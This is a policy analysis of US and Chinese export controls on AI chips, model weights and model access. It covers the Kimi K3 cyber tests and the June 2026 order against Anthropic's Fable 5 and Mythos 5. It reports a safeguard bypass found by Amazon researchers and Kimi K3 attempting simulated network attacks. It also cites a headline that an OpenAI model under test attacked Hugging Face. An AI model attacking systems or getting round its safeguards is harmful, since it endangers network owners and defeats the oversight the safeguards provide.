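Press reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg Intelligence found.

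The gap between Chinese and American models is easier to interpret in months. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was only two months behind.

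The measures differ largely because good models get similar scores on easy tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. On difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. On an unpublished software test, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. The harder tests are more relevant to serious misuse, so the gap that matters for security is probably larger than the press has reported.

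Chips alone cannot explain this gap. Horinger reached its present size two years after the world's largest site reached that size, while Chinese models are only seven or eight months behind. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference by training more efficiently, and 凤凰网 also discusses distillation, which American companies are now trying to restrict. 凤凰网 suggests that the gap may have widened recently because American laboratories increasingly use AI to build their next generation of models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points to the number of competitors, with three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China.

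The timing of changes in the gap is also hard to explain by the chip controls alone. The gap shrank in the first half of 2026, when the controls had been in force for more than three years, and it widened on Artificial Analysis's index before the November 2026 rule on rented computing could have had much effect.

There is some direct evidence that the shortage slowed at least one developer. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The controls have probably set Chinese developers back by some months, but nobody has shown how many.

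### From a slower rival to less misuse

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the chip controls as one half of a strategy to widen the gap in computing power for advanced AI, with American industrial policy as the other half. Preventing misuse in general was never the main purpose of the controls, and they could widen that gap while doing little about criminals, terrorists or even Chinese state hackers.

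The main difficulty, as with the limit on rented computing, is that running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At 8 bits each, they fit into the memory of 35 H100s, so five ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough. Those 40 chips are about one two-thousandth of Horinger's capacity, and renting them at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour would cost $120 an hour. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that small states can realistically run advanced models themselves but cannot train them at the leaders' pace. A well-funded criminal group could presumably run one too.

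Chinese chips also come closer to matching Nvidia's in this kind of work, which depends heavily on memory speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much computing power.

Attackers may not need a Chinese model. The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used an Anthropic model, and a complete ban on chip exports would not have stopped the campaign.

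Chip controls could still reduce misuse by delaying the release of dangerous capabilities in models that anyone can download for free. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If a chip shortage slowed their developers and lengthened the delay from four months to eight, defenders would have twice as long to use the closed models to find and fix software flaws. The benefit would depend on defenders using the time, and it would disappear if a developer in another country released an equally capable open-weight model first.

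The controls can also limit the scale of misuse by a state. An intelligence service that wants to run hundreds of thousands of AI agents at once needs many chips, and it has to compete with Chinese companies for them.

If scarcity pushes Chinese developers to make models that need less computing power and to publish them, the chip controls may end up making misuse easier for everyone else. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links changes in chip supply to more efficient models and the recent boom in open-source releases.

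### Lost sales and a Chinese chip industry

The most visible cost has fallen on Nvidia. After BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 chip in April 2025, the company went a whole quarter without selling any in China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, equal to about 12 per cent of Nvidia's $33.8 billion in data-centre computing revenue. That revenue was still 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to customers outside China. The controls reduced Nvidia's growth, but sales to other buyers made up for much of the loss.

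Jensen Huang makes a more serious objection, which Rhodium summarises. He argues that tighter controls speed up China's development of its own chips and deprive the United States of the chance to keep China dependent on American computing. The mechanism is plausible. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, whose profits pay for better chips. The buyer's engineers then have to fix the faults in Huawei's software, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch.

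Chinese developers are certainly using more domestic hardware:

- James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer on a US blacklist, has built a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. Epoch AI's search found no Chinese site much larger than Horinger, so the working part is probably small.
- Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, reports that DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster, using Huawei's chips. In 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek still served most of its users with Western hardware.
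- The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. China's government wanted a domestic chip industry well before October 2022 and would probably have subsidised one anyway. But the controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to cooperate, and they gave foreign customers of American technology a reason to worry about their supply.

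### Rare earths and other retaliation

China can retaliate by restricting materials that manufacturers elsewhere find hard to replace. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic components. This was mainly a response to American tariffs, but it affected chip policy too. As SemiAnalysis notes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of key materials.

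China went further on 9 October 2025, ten days after the American affiliates rule took effect. It announced rules, due to apply from December, that would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to re-export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. For a component worth $10,000, the threshold would have been $10, compared with $2,500 under the usual American rule. Officials were to review applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

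In November 2025 China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, as part of the truce in which Washington suspended the affiliates rule. When that date came, the two governments extended at least part of the truce by two months. China's commerce ministry introduced the rare-earth rules by announcement and can do so again, so the threat remains even while the rules are suspended.

### The case for tighter controls

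Supporters of tighter controls answer that China's chip industry is short of memory and machinery, and that more customers would not relieve either shortage. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China does not increase Huawei's production in the short run, although higher prices may pay for new factories later. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports also weaken Huang's argument, since a government that turns down American chips is unlikely to let itself depend on them.

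The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, which give three million H200s more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output this year. The Council also says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which seems exaggerated. By Epoch AI's estimates, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output, and a 26-fold increase would be enough even if Nvidia doubled its production in 2027. Huawei is still very unlikely to achieve either increase.

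Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Rhodium reports that Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect AI to begin building its own successors within months. They think the country with the most computing power then could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. On that view, a 12-fold lead in 2027 is very valuable even if it shrinks to fivefold by 2030. Huang and others expect the change to be gradual, in which case a temporary lead is less valuable and the harm from a stronger Chinese chip industry lasts much longer.

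## Export controls on model weights

Chip controls apply before a model is trained. After training, the valuable part is a file of weights, and a government that wants to keep the model out of foreign hands has to control that file.

### Why files are harder to control than chips

Customs officers have no practical way to find model weights leaving a country. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, take up about 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each. They fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can send them abroad in less than 40 minutes. By comparison, a thousand H100 chips fill 125 eight-chip servers and weigh around 16 tonnes.

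A thief can copy model weights without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft. In its 2025 rule on AI exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that weights carry a greater risk of diversion than chips, because a thief can send copies anywhere instantly.

A developer can slow the theft of model weights by capping how fast data leaves its servers. At one megabyte per second, Kimi K3's weights would take 32 days to transfer, which gives security staff time to react. But the cap protects only the developer's own servers, so every copy on a partner's machines adds risk.

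Export controls can't contain a model's weights after they are published, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Controls can therefore either keep a closed model from leaving the country as a file or prevent or delay publication. The United States has tried only the first.

### The American control of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created classification 4E091 for model weights. JD Supra reports that it covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $210 million at $3 an hour. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about a twenty-fifth as many chip-hours.

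An American developer that wanted to send weights abroad would have worked through four questions:

1. **Are the weights public?** If so, it needed no licence.
2. **Did training take 10²⁶ operations or more?** If not, 4E091 did not apply.
3. **Is the model more powerful than the best open-weight model?** Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that weaker closed models were exempt too.
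4. **Who will receive the weights?** A licence exception covered companies based in 18 partner countries. For others, officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

BIS also tried to close two loopholes in the control. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain weights produced outside the United States (Faegre Drinker, 2025). BIS warned American cloud companies about customers that were US subsidiaries of foreign firms, which could train a model in the United States without exporting chips and then send the weights to their parent companies.

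The exemption for published weights followed BIS's usual practice of not controlling public information. BIS also cited a July 2024 report by another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had recommended monitoring open-weight models for the time being rather than restricting them. The third question follows from the exemption, since restricting exports of a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. As open-weight models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed models.

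The rule put no new limits on online access. BIS wanted foreign customers to be able to use the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

BIS states that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091, so there is no record of how well the classification would have worked. It would probably have changed little for the leading American developers, which already had strong commercial reasons to keep their weights secret. It would mainly have imposed security standards on foreign data centres that stored American models. Better security would have done more against theft than the licence requirement, which only restrains exporters who comply with it.

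With 4E091 gone, the control list has no entry written for model weights. BIS can still block a transfer because of the recipient or the intended use, and it can send a company an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a holding category for items without a permanent classification. That would let BIS publish technical criteria that every developer could read.

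### China's Announcement No. 48

China began to move in the opposite direction in 2026. In July its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, was consulting large AI and chip companies about tighter controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI and concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

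The catalogue's restricted part is much longer than its prohibited part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has translated the 2025 edition. Under China's regulations on technology trade, an exporter of a restricted technology first asks for permission to negotiate. Officials should decide within 30 working days. After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the licence, which should take up to 15 more working days.

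The draft puts a large model in the restricted part if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the test that Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) puts in its summary;
- it ranks among the top ten models in the world.

Each test has a different weakness. Usually only the developer knows how much computation the training took, so officials have to rely on its records. Officials can check the number of parameters from the file, but a developer can get under the limit by making the model slightly smaller. A ranking measures performance more directly, but it depends on who does the ranking and on what competitors release. If officials had used Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model would have dropped out of the top ten when the company changed its tests in October 2026, even though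 the model had not changed.

The planned ban on AI-driven generation of malicious code is a sensible measure against misuse, but its scope is unclear. It would presumably cover a program built to produce computer viruses. But a general model that writes ordinary software can often write attack code too, and a ban on every such model would cover most of China's AI industry. The ministry's published answers do not make clear when the ban would apply to a general model.

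### Registration and the treatment of open release

One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology covered by the draft, including exports already under way on that date. Each company decides for itself whether the draft covers its technology. MOFCOM asks for details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The ministry can also require registration in cases the announcement does not list.

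Registration does not require approval, so it informs officials of an export without letting them block it. It could still be useful in takeovers, which can count as exports. According to an April 2026 Caixin headline, China's planning agency demanded that Meta undo its purchase of the AI company Manus. With registration, officials would learn of such a deal before it closed.

How strictly the draft treats a restricted model depends on how the developer supplies it. The table is based on the ministry's answers to reporters, which 凤凰网 published in full.

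| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through a programming interface, app or website | Not a technology export |
| As a small version that runs on the user's device | Not a technology export |
| As a copy on a customer's servers abroad | Licence needed |
| As a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| By publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
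| From weights already public | Outside the catalogue |

The developer therefore faces the strictest procedure when it sells a copy to one known customer, and a much easier one when it gives copies to everyone. This is backwards as protection against misuse but makes more sense as industrial policy, since Chinese developers have won users abroad by publishing their models and the ministry says it wants to encourage open source. The same approach appears in the automatic licences for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there or do joint research.

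Automatic licences give the government advance notice of a release. The government could also use them later to control releases, just by changing how officials review applications. It is not yet clear how registration should work for a public download. Applicants must state who will receive the technology and in which country, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot know either.

Public comments closed on 15 November 2026. The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue.

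### Three models under both countries' tests

Imaginary models help to show how far the two approaches differ. A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × pieces of training text

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The formula counts only these "active" parameters, whereas China's size test counts all of a model's parameters.

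| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pieces of text | Training compute (FLOP) | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 trillion | 300 billion | 60 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
| B | 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| C | 0.8 trillion | 40 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8 |

Suppose all three are closed and a foreign bank wants a copy for its own servers. Classification 4E091 would have covered only Model A, and only if A was more powerful than the best open-weight model. China's draft restricts A for its training compute, B for its size and C for its rank. If two better models appear next month, C drops to tenth and stays restricted, but a third would push it out of the top ten.

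If the developers publish the weights, the American classification would have covered none of the three, and the Chinese draft offers all of them automatic licences. If they sell only online access, neither control applies. The American and Chinese tests therefore differ most for closed models that are transferred as files, which are a small part of the market. Most people download models or use them online, and neither test does much to control either.

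### What the Kimi K3 tests found

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would have met China's size test. Moonshot opened it to online users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American governments' testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

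ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known software flaws and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. The flaws are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Early milestones include crashing the program, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses. On this test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, but never reached the last milestone.

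The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 and step 28.5 for the strongest closed models.

Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders or security software, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and a working attack path built in by its designers. The testers also gave the model initial access to the network. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it such access.

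The number of attempts was also small. Kimi K3 crossed the whole network once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The difference in average steps is better evidence that the closed models were stronger, since it uses more information from each attempt.

However, the practical gap may be smaller than the gap in scores for someone who wants to misuse a model. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which members of the public cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone running a private copy can also try repeatedly without a supplier noticing. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, an early failure might alert the defenders and spoil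 later attempts.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence. Such a licence binds companies that fear a lawsuit but is unlikely to deter criminal groups. The US government could not have blocked the release, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and was publishing its own work. Only the Chinese government could have blocked it, and under that government's October draft the release would have received an automatic licence.

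### What a control can still prevent

Once a capable model is public, chip controls can still limit how many copies an attacker runs. Other controls can cut off help from suppliers, such as a company that hosts the model or adapts it for a military customer. Neither measure does much against a small group that needs only one copy and already has the skill to run it.

Export controls can also protect closed models that are still more capable than the public ones. In July 2026, closed models had a large lead on the hardest attacks, so their weights would have been very useful to an attacker who stole them. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in cyber ability during 2026 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Controls on closed weights therefore protect that lead for only months.

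### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. At an illustrative price of $10 per million pieces of text, a million answers of 2,000 pieces each would cost $20,000 in total, compared with $210 million for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The competitor still needs a good model of its own to start from, but it can skip some of the most expensive work.

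A distilled copy is usually incomplete, because the new model learns best what the original model's answers cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. That would make sense if the closed models had refused to answer questions about attacks, leaving few examples to learn from. The weak results could also have other causes, such as less computing power or less training on security tasks, and the test scores do not show which is responsible.

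If the explanation is right, safeguards that stop a closed model from giving users dangerous help also keep that help out of other models trained on its answers.

Controls on weights do not prevent distillation, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The United States left online access out of its 2025 control, and China leaves it out of its draft, so customers abroad can still collect a model's answers. Developers can limit the number of questions per account, look for groups of accounts that behave alike and withhold a model's full reasoning. These measures work better against a large commercial rival than against one that spreads its questions over many accounts and several months.

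### Should governments restrict open release?

The main argument for restriction is that publishing model weights cannot be undone. If a closed supplier discovers after release that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can add a safeguard the same day and ban the people who exploited the gap. A developer that has published the weights cannot add safeguards to copies others have downloaded or stop those people from using them.

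Security researchers are among the strongest opponents of restriction because they need models they can examine and run themselves. The Kimi K3 assessment is a small example. The institutes tested the model before its weights were public, and its hosting limited them to some of their cyber tests. They could have run more with the weights on their own machines. Running a model themselves also lets defenders check confidential code without sending it to an outside company. In July 2026, Caixin reported in a headline that an OpenAI model under test had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had helped repair the flaws.

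Many researchers could get what they need through supervised access to closed weights, without public release. But the developer or a government would then choose who may study the model. Developers have some reason to refuse critics, and researchers in countries the developer does not serve may be unable to get access.

Competition is another reason for open release. Any company can host a published model, so hosting companies compete on price and service. If only closed models were available, customers would depend on a few suppliers, mostly American, that could raise prices or change their terms. Developers can preserve this benefit without publishing every model, because an open-weight model several months behind the best closed one still gives most businesses an alternative.

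For poorer countries, the main attraction is independence. A hospital that runs its own copy does not lose its service because of a dispute in Washington, as users of Anthropic's models did in June 2026. It can also adapt the model to local languages. But the largest models are still expensive to run. Kimi K3 needs about 40 H100s, which would cost $1.2 million at $30,000 each, before electricity and staff. Small models are much more affordable, and governments have the least reason to restrict them. China presents its policy partly as help for these countries and promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

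Much of the disagreement is about how much a release adds to the models people can already download. Banning a release imposes burdens and prevents almost nothing if an equally capable model is already public. But if a new model would be far ahead in a dangerous ability, even a few months' delay could be valuable. The exemptions in 4E091 used the best open-weight model as a reference point for closed ones. A government could use the same reference point for publication and restrict only releases that go well beyond it in tests of dangerous abilities.

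Such a rule would have covered far fewer models than a fixed limit on training compute. It would also have required reliable tests before release and agreement between governments on the results. Without China's participation, an American rule would not have applied to Kimi K3, because American developers did not publish it.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Opponents of controls on weights often point to American experience with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, while American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke one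 in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

The controls could not contain software that was already public. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so supporters later exported PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the controls violated free speech, but it then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 officials relaxed the controls and let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

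From the government's point of view, the controls partly succeeded, because for several years they kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products sold abroad. But they also did lasting damage by exposing Americans to a weakness meant for foreign communications. In 2015, fifteen years after the controls ended, researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys and that attackers could force browsers to use them.

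The comparison is strongest for published models. In both cases, a government can restrain companies with something to lose but cannot recover a file that has spread, and a foreign supplier can meet any demand that the controls leave unmet.

The comparison with encryption is weaker for closed models. A competent programmer could write strong encryption software from a published description, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. Kimi K3 also could not be exported as a printed book, because at two characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, it would run to more than a billion pages. The free speech argument is harder to make too, because programmers can learn how software works by reading its source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Encryption also mainly protects its users, so its spread made most people safer. A model that can attack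 networks can also help defend them, but it is less certain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from its release.

### Chinese models in American companies

By late 2026, some American politicians were more worried about the use of Chinese models in the United States than about the export of American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November about American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, among others, and attribute the models' appeal to low cost, good performance and easy customisation. They call the companies' reliance on these models a security risk and warn that replacing them later would take years. They want to bar the models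 from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

Some of the risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it runs downloaded weights on its own servers, its data need not go to China, whereas a Chinese online service might send it there. Hidden flaws are harder to rule out because testers cannot try every input, so a ban is easier to justify in a power station than in a travel app. Neither ban would hinder an attacker, who could still download the same model.

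The proposal for American open models is also hard to reconcile with any plan to restrict publication. An American model would attract companies only if it were about as good as the Chinese ones, and once published, it would be available to the foreign users whom export controls are meant to exclude.

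## Export controls on access to running models

Most foreign customers of the leading American developers receive only a model's answers to their prompts, not a copy of the model. BIS had long treated similar online services as outside export law, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. The department lifted the requirement after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it, so it is still unsettled whether a prompt and its answer amount to an export.

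### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, explains that Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with restrictions on sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. The partners use it for defensive cybersecurity in a programme called Project Glasswing.

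Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint, quotes the letter's main requirement, that Anthropic obtain an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any country or "foreign person". The letter set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Harvard Law Review, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The order therefore covered a bank in Tokyo, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers in California.

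HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An internet address roughly indicates a user's location but not their citizenship.

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption applied only to Mythos 5 and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. In *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, Fatimah (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were approved, but could not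 identify them. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Two accounts of why it happened

Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was and how the company responded.

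Lutnick gave no factual reason in his letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the government's case in public. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, a partner that both sides trusted showed the government the weakness, which could make the model usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the government used export controls as a last resort after the company refused. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

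Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He told the committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, carries out such assessments.

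Anthropic set out its objections on the evening of the order, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had received only verbal evidence, and the one demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. The company argued that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including a Chinese open-weight model, could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer who sued over the order.)

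Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the government has not published its technical evidence. Anthropic did not respond in either of its statements to Sacks's claim that it refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. It does report that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. However, Anthropic published that remark as part of a settlement and had an incentive to choose the most favourable wording.

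Politics may have played a part in the June order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. He adds that even if the government's technical case was sound, the lack of a standard way to test such claims would be a problem.

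### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

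Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones, and that this stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also offered to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

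Most of these commitments have little to do with foreigners. The classifier applies equally to American and foreign users, and early government testing resembles a pre-release review more than an export licence. The department used its power over exports to obtain safeguards that it had no clear authority to require directly.

### The law on model access as an export

An export licence requirement applies only when an item that the law covers is transferred. For a model on an American server, Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might treat as the export. The table shows what would follow from each.

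| What counts as the export | Who would need permission | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff with access to the file; recipients of a copy abroad | Strong |
| Certain answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive those answers | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Weak |

Export control law fits model weights best because weights are a file that someone can hand over. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of these employees may be the people best able to fix a fault in the safeguards. The June order also covered foreign employees, for two weeks in the case of Mythos 5.

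A control on particular answers would rely on the definition of "technology", which includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a foreign user got instructions from a model for building controlled attack software, those instructions might qualify as technology. The government would have to name the controlled item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter to Anthropic did not name one. Such a control would not cover most of what foreigners ask a general model.

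The department chose the broadest version and treated access itself as a "release" of the model. Its earlier guidance makes this hard to defend. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule it added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. A user who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract learns nothing about its weights or design.

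The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories practise on its models. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. The comparison is inexact because distillation is practical and companies use it on a large scale. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on customers who collect millions of answers, but would not explain why a Canadian office needs a licence to draft letters with the model.

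Lutnick also relied on two specific powers. One of them, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence by letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give such a finding some factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used the power against every foreigner in every country. BIS could argue that an intelligence service would buy access through a company in a friendly country. This concern is realistic because Chinese companies have bought Anthropic's services through foreign subsidiaries, but it supports ownership checks better than a ban on all foreigners.

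The other power, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Six days after the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that BIS letters of this kind do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. That describes BIS's practice but does not show that it satisfies the act.

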